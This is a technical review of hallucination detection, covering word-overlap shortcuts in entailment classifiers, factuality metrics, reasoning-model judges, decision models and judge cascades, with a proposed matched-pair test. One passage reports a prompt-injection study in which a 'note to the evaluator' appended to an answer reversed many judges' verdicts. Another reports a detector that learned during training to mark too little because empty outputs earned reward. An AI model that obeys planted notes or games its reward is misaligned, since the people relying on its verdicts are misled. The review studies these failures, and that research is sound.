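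False answers can even resemble the source more than true ones do, as Faujdar and Kadvani found in HaluEval. Using overlap scores to label benchmark answers also causes problems because the scores have their own pattern of errors, according to *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026).

### How classifiers learn the shortcut

An entailment classifier takes both texts as input, so it could in principle detect the "not". Whether it learns to do so depends on whether that improves its accuracy on the training examples. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) searched MNLI, the NLI dataset behind many such classifiers, for pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. The premise entailed the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs but not in the other 261. A classifier that labels every such pair "entailment" is therefore right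 89% of the time.

Even the 261 exceptions do little to stop a classifier from relying on word overlap. In 133 of them, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier can learn a separate rule for those and keep using word overlap for everything else.

McCoy and colleagues then built a test called HANS, in which the shortcut is wrong half the time. It has 30,000 sentence pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 templates. Each hypothesis uses only words from its premise. They chose nouns and verbs that still make sense when the nouns are swapped, so that a classifier can't reject "The lawyer visited the doctors" as implausible. They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant construction.

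All four models they tested had high scores on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, they were almost always right when the answer was "entailment". On the other half, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. The best of them overall was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and even its results varied greatly with the type of sentence:

| Premise | Hypothesis, which does not follow | BERT's accuracy |
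|---|---|---|
| The judge called the lawyer | The lawyer called the judge | 0% |
| The actor and the doctor saw the artist | The actor saw the doctor | 39% |
| If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced | The doctor resigned | 49% |
| If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced | The lawyer danced | 0% |

The last row has the same form as a common error in customer support. A policy reads, "If you cancel after 30 days, you pay a fee," and the chatbot tells everyone, "You pay a fee."

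The word-overlap shortcut seems to come more from the training data than from the network. Other researchers had found that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects in grammar tests, so it had the information to notice when they were swapped. Adding HANS-like examples to the training set also reduced the problem. However, HANS doesn't measure how often the shortcut causes errors in practice. Some of its sentences, such as "The judge by the actor stopped the banker", would be strange in a real answer.

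### Larger models and longer training

*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) defines a model's reliance on overlap as its accuracy on high-overlap pairs where the shortcut works, minus its accuracy on high-overlap pairs where the shortcut fails. A model that always follows the shortcut has a reliance of 100 points, and one that ignores it should be near 0.

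Several models were trained on MNLI and tested on the part of HANS that covers general word overlap. Each figure is the median of six training runs, except in the last column, which gives the average of the two accuracies.

| Model | Passes through the training data | Accuracy where the shortcut works | Accuracy where it fails | Reliance | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 97.3% | 3.6% | 93.7 | 50% |
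| BERT-base | 6 | 62.0% | 43.5% | 18.5 | 53% |
| BERT-large | 1 | 91.1% | 27.6% | 63.5 | 59% |
| BERT-large | 6 | 82.6% | 68.0% | 14.6 | 75% |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 99.4% | 9.7% | 89.7 | 55% |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 98.0% | 76.8% | 21.2 | 87% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 99.8% | 81.4% | 18.4 | 91% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 99.6% | 92.4% | 4.2 | 96% |

Larger models and models trained for longer rely less on word overlap. This is hard to see in ordinary test scores, because accuracy on MNLI itself ranged only from 83.8% to 89.3% across the eight rows.

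Low reliance can be misleading, so the table also has an average column. After six passes, BERT-base had a reliance of 18.5, lower than RoBERTa-base's, but its accuracy was close to chance on both halves. It no longer labeled everything "entailment", but it hadn't learned when that label was correct, whereas RoBERTa-large had.

The improvement doesn't carry over to every task. Bandel and colleagues also trained models to recognize paraphrases and tested them on pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" RoBERTa-large's reliance on word overlap was still 70.9 points after six passes through the training data.

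More recent tests confirm that BERT-base, the smallest of these models, still has the problem. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, trained it on MNLI ten times. It averaged 84% on MNLI and 52% on HANS, where it labeled 94.7% of the pairs "entailment". In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT-base was right on only 9.5% of the overlap pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. A training method that searches for shortcuts and discounts them raised this to 54.3% and lowered MNLI accuracy by about one point, though the result varied widely between runs.

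Large language models do much better on HANS but not perfectly. Min and colleagues measured 82% accuracy for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, with no examples in its prompt. When they added a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning, accuracy rose to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MNLI. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences, so GPT-4o rejected more pairs of every kind. A model may therefore score higher on HANS because it rejects more pairs, not because it understands them better. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MNLI. Its training method improved their HANS scores mostly on pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning had left the models accepting too many pairs with overlapping words.

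These results come from general entailment models, not the detectors people now deploy. Most of those detectors are larger than BERT-base, and MiniCheck's training data is designed to pair the same document with both labels, so they probably rely on overlap less. HHEM-2.1-Open is about as small as BERT-base but was trained on different data, so its reliance on overlap could be higher or lower.

### Evidence from summary detectors

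*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) examined FactCC and DAE, two entailment-based detectors for summaries. It compared their scores with human ratings of news summaries from 16 systems, and with a simple measure called density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its article.

| Detector | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with density |
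|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

A detector's scores can correlate somewhat with density without being biased, because copied text is more likely to be faithful. But density had only a modest correlation with the human ratings, about the same as DAE's, so an unbiased detector should correlate with density about that strongly. DAE's correlation with density was about twice as high.

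The consequences showed up when Durmus and colleagues used the detectors to decide which of two summarization systems was more faithful. Over all pairs of systems, DAE agreed with the human ratings 80% of the time and density 81%. When they compared only systems that were highly faithful and copied little, agreement dropped to 38% for DAE and 40% for density, both below the 50% expected by chance. These were the best systems of the time and the ones developers most wanted to compare.

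They also tried to remove the bias by training a new detector alongside a second component that learned to predict density from the detector's internal representation, and adjusting the detector to make that prediction fail. The new detector agreed with people on 85% of all pairs and on 59% of the difficult ones, which isn't much better than chance. A detector on the same base network without this treatment agreed with them on only 28% of the difficult pairs, so the gain came from the training method.

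In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested newer detectors, including AlignScore and MiniCheck. They trained a small neural network to predict human verdicts using only surface features, such as shared word pairs, shared names and the ratio of source length to summary length. They called a summary easy if this network was confidently right about it and hard if it was confidently wrong. Every detector did best on the easy summaries and worst on the hard ones, with the sharpest drops for older methods such as SummaC. These results are consistent with detectors relying on surface features but don't prove it, since summaries that fool a simple network may also be harder to judge for other reasons.

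The experiments with edited summaries are more direct. They compared two kinds of change to summaries with known errors: a person's minimal correction of the error, and rewrites by a language model that were meant to leave the facts alone. A good detector's score should change after the correction but not after the rewrites. Adding an irrelevant sentence copied from the source greatly raised most detectors' scores for a faulty summary, often by as much as fixing the error did. For detectors that average over sentences, this is partly because the copied sentence's high score raises the mean.

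Averaging can't explain everything Ramprasad and Wallace found. Appending "The document discusses" to a claim that water has "structural memory" raised MiniCheck's support score from 0.005 to 0.49. They chose that example because it is striking, but on average such phrases raised the scores of SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a real correction did. "The document discusses" contains no facts and need not appear in the source, so word overlap can't be the only shortcut. These detectors seem to have learned that some wording is typical of faithful summaries.

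GPT-4o-mini, a small general model prompted to act as a judge, was much steadier under all these edits, but it sometimes relied on information from its training over the source. When the source was rewritten to contradict well-known facts, the model preferred the unsupported but true summary in 3.1% of cases, compared with a 0.2% rate of comparable errors when the source was accurate.

### Paraphrases mistaken for errors

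An unrelated study of hiring, *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), found false alarms from MiniCheck. The researchers had four language models write nearly a million summaries of synthetic résumés to see whether an applicant's name affected the wording. Three sentences of each summary had to stick to the résumé, and the researchers used MiniCheck to check them. To find out what a low score meant, they examined 50 flagged sentences, each the third sentence of a summary. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one author sorted them independently.

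| Verdict on the flagged sentence | Author | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase that the résumé supports | 40 | 42 | 43 |
| Mild deviation, such as added praise | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Real hallucination | 3 | 4 | 1 |

By the author's count, only 6% of the flagged sentences were real hallucinations, or 20% including mild deviations. With only 50 sentences checked, the true share of real hallucinations could be from about 1% to 17%. The researchers also flagged any sentence with a support score below 0.6 instead of MiniCheck's usual 0.5, which brings in more borderline cases.

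The audit covers only flagged sentences, so it gives MiniCheck's precision, not its false-positive rate, and doesn't show that MiniCheck wrongly flags 80% of paraphrases. Precision is low for almost any detector when nearly all the answers are sound. It is reasonable to guess that low word overlap caused the flags, but the researchers didn't measure how many words the flagged sentences shared with the résumés, and other causes are possible. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that the supported claims MiniCheck rejected tended to be vague or to need an extra step of reasoning. On biographies with human labels, MiniCheck's accuracy was 83.1%, close to GPT-4o's 84.3%.

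Larger systems also reject paraphrases, sometimes for reasons unrelated to word overlap. *SEVA* (2026) describes a language model trained to verify claims. In one example, the source is "The new regulation was enacted with the goal of lowering greenhouse gas output." The model rejected the claim "The policy was implemented to reduce emissions" because "emissions" is a broader term than "greenhouse gas output." Its training had rewarded it more for naming a specific error than for accepting a claim, so it tended to report errors in doubtful cases.

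### Current models on near-identical answers

The best recent test of the opposite mistake is *MedFabric* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a set of 646 pairs of medical answers in which the true and false versions usually differ by a single edit. In one pair, one version reports increased mortality "with" head injuries and the other "without". The median ROUGE-L between the two versions is 0.95, so they have almost the same overlap with any source.

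Kwok and colleagues wanted to remove another shortcut. In MedHallu, the dataset they started from, people wrote the true answers and a language model wrote the false ones. A classifier using only surface features told them apart 80–88% of the time. On MedFabric, where a language model wrote both, it was right only 31–56% of the time.

Given the correct passage, an entailment classifier (DeBERTa trained on MNLI) reached a macro-F1 of 56.6%. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, reached 71.1%, and GPT-4o reached 91.3%. Giving every answer the same verdict would score 33.3%. DeBERTa was therefore poor at detecting single-word changes, although unfamiliar medical vocabulary may partly explain its low score.

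Negations were the hardest edits to catch. One detector that used the evidence caught 58.8% of them, compared with 76.5% of changed numbers and 82.4% of reversed directions, such as "higher" for "lower". Reversed directions make up only 3% of the benchmark, so the 82.4% figure is based on few cases. A number is easy to look up in the passage, but a negation leaves every other word in place.

They found that an answer's overlap with the evidence did not predict whether detectors would catch the error, which counts against overlap as a general explanation. The correctness of the evidence mattered a great deal. For strong judges with the right passage, overlap may no longer be the main problem. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) did find that language models judged entailment less accurately when the two texts shared less wording, but those texts also tended to be longer, so the cause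 is unclear.

*Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an "overlap bias" in small judges that is easy to confuse with this one. The judges increasingly preferred a machine-written summary to a human one as the two became less alike. This preference between summaries has no direct bearing on whether a judge can tell if a source supports a claim.

### A matched-pair test

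Anyone with a detector and some sources can measure its reliance on overlap. The idea is to change the truth of an answer while holding its overlap fixed, and then to change its overlap while holding its truth fixed. For the shop, four answers are enough to show the design:

| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Copied wording | "Orders cancelled after 60 days are charged a fee." (0.89) | "Orders cancelled after 10 days are charged a fee." (0.89) |
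| New wording | "You will pay extra if you cancel on day 45." (0) | "You will pay extra if you cancel on day 15." (0) |

A full test could work as follows:

1. Collect 50 claims that the sources support. Write each one in the source's own words and again in different words.
2. Make an unsupported version of both by changing one thing: a negation, a number, who did what to whom, or a condition.
3. Calculate ROUGE-L between each version and the passage it is based on. Keep a claim only if the true and false versions score within about 0.05 of each other and the copied and reworded versions are far apart.
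4. Ask someone who doesn't know the intended labels to check all 200 answers against the sources.
5. Run the detector and count its errors separately in each of the four groups.

The human check matters because automatic edits often go wrong. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) uses software to confirm that two prompts differ only by the inserted negation, but warns that the edit can still change the meaning in unintended ways, as when "never" adds a claim about time. In MedFabric, reviewers checked answers meant to be false and confirmed a factual error in 85.8% of them. Most of the rest added claims that the evidence neither stated nor contradicted.

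The test should also include some true answers with negations, such as "Orders cancelled after 30 days are not free." Otherwise, a detector that treats every "not" as an error will look better than it is.

Another option is to edit the source and leave the answer alone. If the policy changes from 30 days to 90, "You will pay extra if you cancel on day 45" becomes unsupported, but its wording and ROUGE-L score stay the same. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) does this at scale to test search systems. A language model writes the opposite of a claim, a further check tests whether both could be true, and the model then edits the passage that supported the original. Only 54% of the 116,842 candidates remained. Most of the losses occurred because the model couldn't find a supporting passage to edit.

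Suppose a detector gives these results, with 50 answers in each group:

| | Supported answers wrongly flagged | Unsupported answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Copied wording | 2 (4%) | 30 (60%) |
| New wording | 15 (30%) | 5 (10%) |

The detector's balanced accuracy is 74%, but it is right on 93% of the answers where word overlap suggests the correct label (copied and supported, or reworded and unsupported) and on only 55% of the others. Subtracting the second figure from the first, as Bandel and colleagues do, but with low-overlap answers included, gives a reliance of 38 points. As with BERT-base, reliance should be read alongside accuracy, because a detector that guesses at random also has a reliance near 0.

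Results can depend on the threshold, so it helps to compare raw scores too. For each claim, the detector should give the reworded true version a higher support score than the copied false one. A detector that relies mainly on overlap will usually get this wrong, and changing the threshold won't fix it. With 50 answers in a group, a miss rate of 60% has a margin of error of about ±14 points, so comparing two similar detectors takes several hundred answers per group.

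## How reasoning-model judges and decision models work

A judge is a general language model prompted to give a verdict. Unlike most of the small classifiers, it can take the source, the user's instructions and the answer together, and a developer can describe any kind of error to it in plain English. A reasoning-model judge works through intermediate steps before giving its verdict. A decision model takes the same input but returns only a probability for each permitted verdict.

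### A judge's prompt and its verdict

A judge's prompt needs a criterion, the material to apply it to and a format for the verdict. To check the shop's self-contradicting answer, a prompt could have these parts:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Does the answer contain two statements that cannot both be true? Ignore all other errors. |
| Source | "Orders cancelled after 30 days are charged a fee." |
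| Instruction | The answer may have at most two sentences. |
| Question | A customer who cancelled on day 45 asks whether they have to pay. |
| Answer | "A fee applies because you cancelled on day 45. You owe nothing." |
| Procedure | List the claims in the answer, compare each with the others, and quote any two that conflict. |
| Format | Return a record with three fields: quotes, reason and verdict (yes or no). |

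A reasoning-model judge might then proceed as follows:

1. It lists three claims: the customer cancelled on day 45, a fee applies, and the customer owes nothing.
2. It compares them in pairs. The date is compatible with both other claims, but a fee that applies is money owed, so the second and third conflict.
3. It looks for a reading that makes both true. The shop could have waived the fee, or the customer could have paid it already, but the answer mentions neither.
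4. It returns the quotes "A fee applies" and "You owe nothing", a one-sentence reason and the verdict "yes".

This verdict does not depend on the policy page. A judge that reached "yes" because "You owe nothing" conflicts with the page would also wrongly flag an answer containing only those three words. Asking for two quotes from the answer makes this mistake visible. The verdict comes last in the record because a language model generates text in order, so only reasoning written before the verdict can influence it.

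To detect fabrication, the developer would change the criterion so that the judge compares each claim with the source and the customer's question. This judge can check claims one at a time, but a judge of self-contradiction has to see them together. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) includes a similar prompt for detecting conflicts with retrieved passages. The model has to list the hallucinated words, or return an empty list if there are none.

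Detectors also seem to give better verdicts when they quote the source. Huang, Wen and colleagues (*RLSeek*, 2026) found that wrong verdicts by reasoning detectors were strongly associated with reasoning that didn't quote the source. They trained a detector to quote the relevant passage at every step, and it marked hallucinations more accurately on two datasets with little extra reasoning. A judge's stated reason still needs checking. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) found that a small reasoning verifier's errors included confident justifications that the document did not support.

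Too much information in a prompt can also make a judge less accurate. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tested judges that could see both an answer and the reasoning behind it. Seeing the reasoning led weak judges, such as Qwen3-8B, to accept more answers, and they usually agreed less with the correct labels. The reasoning often started from a false premise but was consistent from there on, which made it persuasive.

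### What reasoning adds

The cleanest way to measure the effect of reasoning is to run one model with and without it on the same answers. Two studies did this on marking the hallucinated words in an answer. *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used RAGTruth, the collection of human-marked answers also used to train LettuceDetect. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combined six human-marked datasets covering question answering, summaries, biographies, translation and text written from structured data.

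| Model | Test data | F1 without reasoning | F1 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RAGTruth | 16.0% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | RAGTruth | 29.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | SHAM-Bench | 29.8% | 44.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | SHAM-Bench | 38.3% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | SHAM-Bench | 42.5% | 49.8% |

The two studies' results probably differ in part because of how they calculate F1. Su and colleagues pool the marked text of all answers, so a sound answer left unmarked adds nothing to the score. Huang and Lane average over answers, so leaving a sound answer unmarked counts as a success. Much of Qwen3-4B's gain came from sound answers, where its average score rose from 0.13 to 0.67 because it marked correct text less often. The OLMo comparison is also less controlled than the others, since it uses two separately trained versions of the model.

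Reasoning lowered scores in three of Huang and Lane's eighteen comparisons, although they write that it helped every model on every task. Qwen3-4B got slightly worse on biographies and translations, and OLMo fell from 0.670 to 0.539 on questions with a source. GPT-5-mini improved most on text written from structured data (0.321 to 0.528) and barely improved on open questions (0.386 to 0.402).

Su and colleagues also ran their models up to 100 times per answer and kept the attempt closest to the human marks. Reasoning helped a great deal under this selection, so the models could reach the right marks by reasoning but seldom did on the first try. Human marks aren't available in deployment, so Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the model during training for attempts that matched them. At first the model learned to mark too little, because an empty list earned the full reward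 on every sound answer, while a faulty answer required precise marks. Halving the weight of predictions that an answer was sound corrected most of this.

The trained 7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 55.9%, compared with 50.1% for the same base model fine-tuned on the same data without reasoning. The two also differ in training method, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. OpenAI's much larger o3 reached 51.2% without special training. GPT-5 reached only 42.2%. It found 71% of the hallucinated text, but only 30% of the text it marked was hallucinated.

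How much reasoning helps a detector depends on the type of error. *SOPO* (2026) trained a detector with guided reasoning and found little benefit for wrong numbers and dates, which a detector can catch by matching the figures. On short logical errors, F1 rose from 0.309 with standard reinforcement learning to 0.402 with a guiding question, and to 0.557 when a written analysis was added to the question. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that reasoning made Qwen3 models catch more hallucinations and answer "uncertain" less often.

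There is more evidence on a related task, choosing the better of two answers. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-4B on RewardBench, a standard collection of such pairs.

| Type of pair | Plain prompt | With a written rubric | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy chat | 95.1% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 68.9% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 95.3% | 87.7% |
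| Mathematics and code | 77.1% | 78.5% | 96.1% |

Reasoning helped most where a judge had to work something out. For safety, explicit rules helped more, which is relevant to any shop with a written policy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, likewise found the largest gains in mathematics and code, with small gains and some losses on safety and factual knowledge. In the losses they examined, the judge had brought in irrelevant considerations. A judge checking the shop's answer could make this mistake by deciding that the shop must have waived the fee.

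Longer reasoning isn't reliably better. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro at two settings. The higher setting used about four times as much reasoning and cost four times as much, but agreement with the labels stayed at 84.0%. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement did improve, from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trained a small fact-checker to reason and found that balanced accuracy was highest when the reasoning was of medium length. The model tended to accept claims because of shared words when its reasoning was very short, and to reject supported claims when it was very long, though difficult claims may also cause long reasoning.

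There is little evidence for the other two error types. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) found that on LLMBar, a set of pairs that test instruction following, reasoning raised Qwen3.5-4B's score from 67.3% to 84.7% but GPT-5.6's only from 87.8% to 89.6%. None of these comparisons includes separate results for self-contradiction.

### Weaknesses and remedies

A judge's verdicts depend on how its prompt is worded. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) reworded the criterion for 48 examples, and the judges they tested changed up to four verdicts each. Developers can tune a prompt on labelled examples, but a handful isn't enough. Huang and Lane let a program rewrite their prompts using five examples per task from each dataset, and GPT-5-mini's F1 went from 0.498 to 0.497, rising on summaries and falling on open questions. Stating the rules in the prompt, as in the safety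 rubric, helps more on tasks that have well-defined rules.

Judges can also prefer answers by the same model (self-preference) or by related models (family bias). *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) measures both with a regression, a statistical method that can separate these preferences from real differences in quality. Most research on these biases concerns choosing between answers, so their size in hallucination detection is uncertain. Fabrications are a plausible risk, since a model that invented a fact may accept it when judging its own answer. Hiding model names from the judge removes one cue. Using a judge from another company is a stronger precaution, but it doesn't help with mistakes that models from different companies share.

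A model's training data doesn't cover events after its cutoff. Bulgaria became the euro area's 21st member in January 2026, so a judge with older training data might flag "21 members" as an error. The obvious remedy is to give the judge a current document. When Li and colleagues tested three models on general answers without a source, the models agreed with the human labels only 53.5–56% of the time, with an average confidence above 90%. On summaries with a source, agreement was about 69%. This is only indirect evidence that a source helps with recent events, because the two datasets differ in other ways and neither isolates such events. Even with a source, a judge may rely on its training data instead, as GPT-4o-mini sometimes did.

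The same request can produce different verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, twice on 82 items and got the same verdict on 71. Repeating each judgement and combining the results removes some of this variation but not the errors a judge makes every time. When Jayarao and colleagues combined several runs of Qwen3-4B, average accuracy rose by about one point, but the computation tripled. Companies also change hosted models without notice, according to *Reliability without Validity* (2026). The practical safeguards are to fix the model version, where the company allows it, and to rerun a labelled test set regularly.

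Cost is the most predictable problem. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting cost about $12 per 1,000 verdicts and typically took 1.9 seconds per verdict. A company that checked 10,000 replies a day for three errors separately would pay about $365 a day. Asking about several criteria in one request reduces the cost. Rao and Callison-Burch's judges cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much when they judged one criterion at a time, and the study's main conclusions were the same either way. Zhang and colleagues trained a router that switches reasoning on only where it is likely to help. Another option is to use a cheaper kind of model for the easy cases.

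### Decision models

*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) defines a decision model as one that receives a state s, a question q and a set of options O, and returns a probability p(o | s, q, O) for each option o. The verdict is the option with the highest probability, and that probability is the model's confidence. For the shop, the state s would contain the policy, instruction, question and answer. The question q would be whether the answer contradicts itself, and the options would be "yes" and "no". The model might return 0.92 for "yes" and 0.08 for "no".

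A decision model does all of this in a single pass through the network, whereas a language model needs one pass for every token it writes and may write thousands while reasoning. Developers can get a similar result from an ordinary language model by labelling the options A and B and reading the probability it gives each letter as the next token. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that light fine-tuning closes most of the gap between this method and purpose-built models.

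TypeSafe's Jev was the first of these models and entered early access on September 15, 2026. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) collects what is public about it. TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, and reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds. It has not published the architecture or the training data. Perplexity's Decider is fine-tuned from the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Its weights are downloadable, and it costs $0.02 per million input tokens through Perplexity's service. Liquid AI makes d1, and OpenAI offers GPT-6 Luna Decisions. A community index lists more than 170 such models.

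Decision models' probabilities are useful but need care. In tests of choosing the better of two answers, Subramanian measured an expected calibration error of 0.019 for Jev, 0.031 for d1 and 0.038 for a newer Perplexity Decider, compared with 0.038 to 0.087 for four general-purpose judges. When the outcome was uncertain and the true probabilities could be calculated, *General Decision Models* (2026) found that Jev picked the most likely option well but overstated its probability. Jev's yes-or-no probabilities are also better for ranking cases than for classifying them at a threshold of 0.5, according to *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026). A detector built on Jev therefore needs a threshold tuned on labelled answers.

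Decision models return no reason and no quotes, so anyone reviewing a flag has to find the error again. Some are also easy to manipulate. Subramanian appended a "note to the evaluator" to the worse of two answers. The note reversed 23% of Jev's correct verdicts and 49% of those of another model, Mercury-Decide, but under 5% for d1 and the Perplexity model. It reversed at most 2.3% for the four general-purpose judges, but 77% for the small Qwen3.5-4B without reasoning. A chatbot that repeats text from a customer could pass such a note to the judge.

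### Accepting confident verdicts and escalating the rest

Li and colleagues compared Jev with 14 general language models and two models trained to rank answers. Jev cost $0.044 per 1,000 verdicts, 277 times less than GPT-6 Astra, and typically took 0.15 seconds. On 3,000 short HaluEval answers with a source, Jev was right 87.3% of the time and GPT-6 88.4%. Jev caught about as many false answers as GPT-6 (80.1% against 79.6%) but accepted fewer correct ones (94.4% against 97.1%).

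The gap widened when a judge had to derive the verdict rather than read it in the text. Jev trailed by 13 points on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. A judge can answer "Does a fee apply on day 45?" by reading, but has to calculate to check a refund after a 12% fee. Subramanian found that a reference answer can turn a task that requires deriving the verdict into one that only requires reading. References written by GPT-5.6 raised Jev's accuracy from 82.3% to 91.4% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs with one objectively correct answer. That is close to the 93.1% that GPT-5.6 scored with reasoning. But on RewardBench 2, where judges chose among four answers, references lowered Jev's accuracy from 81.7% to 75.4%.

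Jev was mostly less confident where it was less accurate. On the 3,744 items from HaluEval, RewardBench and JudgeBench where its confidence was at least 0.9, Jev was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 94.4%. On the other 1,106 items, Jev was right 67.7% of the time and GPT-6 75.0%. Li and colleagues therefore built a cascade that accepts Jev's confident verdicts and sends the other items to GPT-6.

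They set the threshold on a small labelled sample that both models have judged. For each item, d is 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only GPT-6 is right, and 0 otherwise. With n items, mean d̄ and standard deviation s, the rule picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

d̄ − 1.645 × s/√n ≥ −0.02

The left side is a pessimistic estimate of the change in accuracy, so the rule allows a loss of at most two points. Suppose the cascade loses two items out of 100 and gains none. Then d̄ is −0.02 and s is about 0.14, so the left side is about −0.043 and the rule rejects the threshold. In Li and colleagues' simulations with about 100 labels, a simpler rule that used only d̄ lost more than two points about 45% of the time, compared with about 5% for the cautious rule.

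| Test | Sent to GPT-6 | Cascade's accuracy | GPT-6 alone | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 1,340 pairs | 25% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, 270 pairs | 65% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
| Live test, 570 new pairs | 74% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 76% |

Li and colleagues fixed the thresholds before running these tests, using the simpler rule for the first two and the cautious one for the live test. The savings shrink as the task gets harder for Jev. On HaluEval, a threshold of 0.9 sent 17% of answers to GPT-6 and kept nearly all of GPT-6's accuracy at a fifth of the cost, but they calculated this result afterwards from the same answers.

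A cascade also relies on the first model having low confidence when it is wrong. When the worse answer in a pair was more elaborately written, 7.9% of Jev's confident verdicts were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate. On general answers without a source, its confidence was no better than chance at identifying its errors, so changing the confidence threshold can't fix the problem.

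### Errors that different judges share

Rao and Callison-Burch asked whether a second judge would correct a decision model's mistakes. They had two decision models, Jev and the Perplexity Decider, and three of the cheaper language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek make the same 5,003 judgements from seven human-labelled benchmarks. The tasks included grading essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, but each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

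The judges often made the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of graded ratings and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same items. Of these 252 verdicts, 96.0% gave the same wrong answer as Jev, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the same companies repeated 95% of Jev's errors and 80% of the Decider's.

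This limits what a cascade can gain. A cascade improves on its second judge only when the first model correctly decides an item, without passing it on, that the second would get wrong, and there were few such items. When the second judge was one of the cheaper language models, cascades starting with Jev beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Many still cut costs by more than half.

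The results look less favourable than Li and colleagues' partly because the tasks differ. On JudgeBench, where each pair has an objectively correct answer, GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors. Essay and dialogue ratings depend more on conventions that the human raters may have followed but the written criteria left out, so every judge given the same criteria would miss them. Checking a claim against a policy page is more like the JudgeBench tasks, although Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test it.

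The two studies agree, however, about the verdicts that a cascade keeps. In Li and colleagues' data, Jev had a confidence of 1 on 2,332 items, and GPT-6 was right or wrong on the same ones with only two exceptions. Jev was wrong on about 2% of these items according to the benchmark labels, and sending them to GPT-6 would have corrected almost none of the errors. To find such errors, a team needs people to check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

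## Detecting fabrication

The word "fabrication" covers three cases, and a detector needs different evidence for each.

| Case | Example | Evidence of the error |
|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't mention the claim | "The fee is $15." | No passage on the policy page gives an amount |
| The source contradicts the claim | "Cancelling after 30 days is free." | The sentence about the fee |
| There is no source | A legal brief cites a court decision that doesn't exist | Court records, or signs that the model was guessing |

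A detector has to check the whole source to establish that it doesn't mention a claim, whereas it can show a contradiction by quoting one passage. If the source is truncated, the detector can wrongly flag claims that are supported only in the missing text.

Invented court decisions are a well-documented problem. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a US case in which a federal court sanctioned three lawyers after eight of the nine citations from their firm's AI tool proved fictitious. By November 2026, a public database listed 2,292 cases involving fabricated or suspect AI content. Supplying a source text reduces fabrication but doesn't eliminate it. On Vectara's October 2026 leaderboard, the latest models from four leading companies hallucinated in between 6.5% and 19.2% of their summaries of supplied text.

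### Borderline claims

People disagree about some claims even when they can check the source, so a detector's score depends partly on how a benchmark's makers settled those cases.

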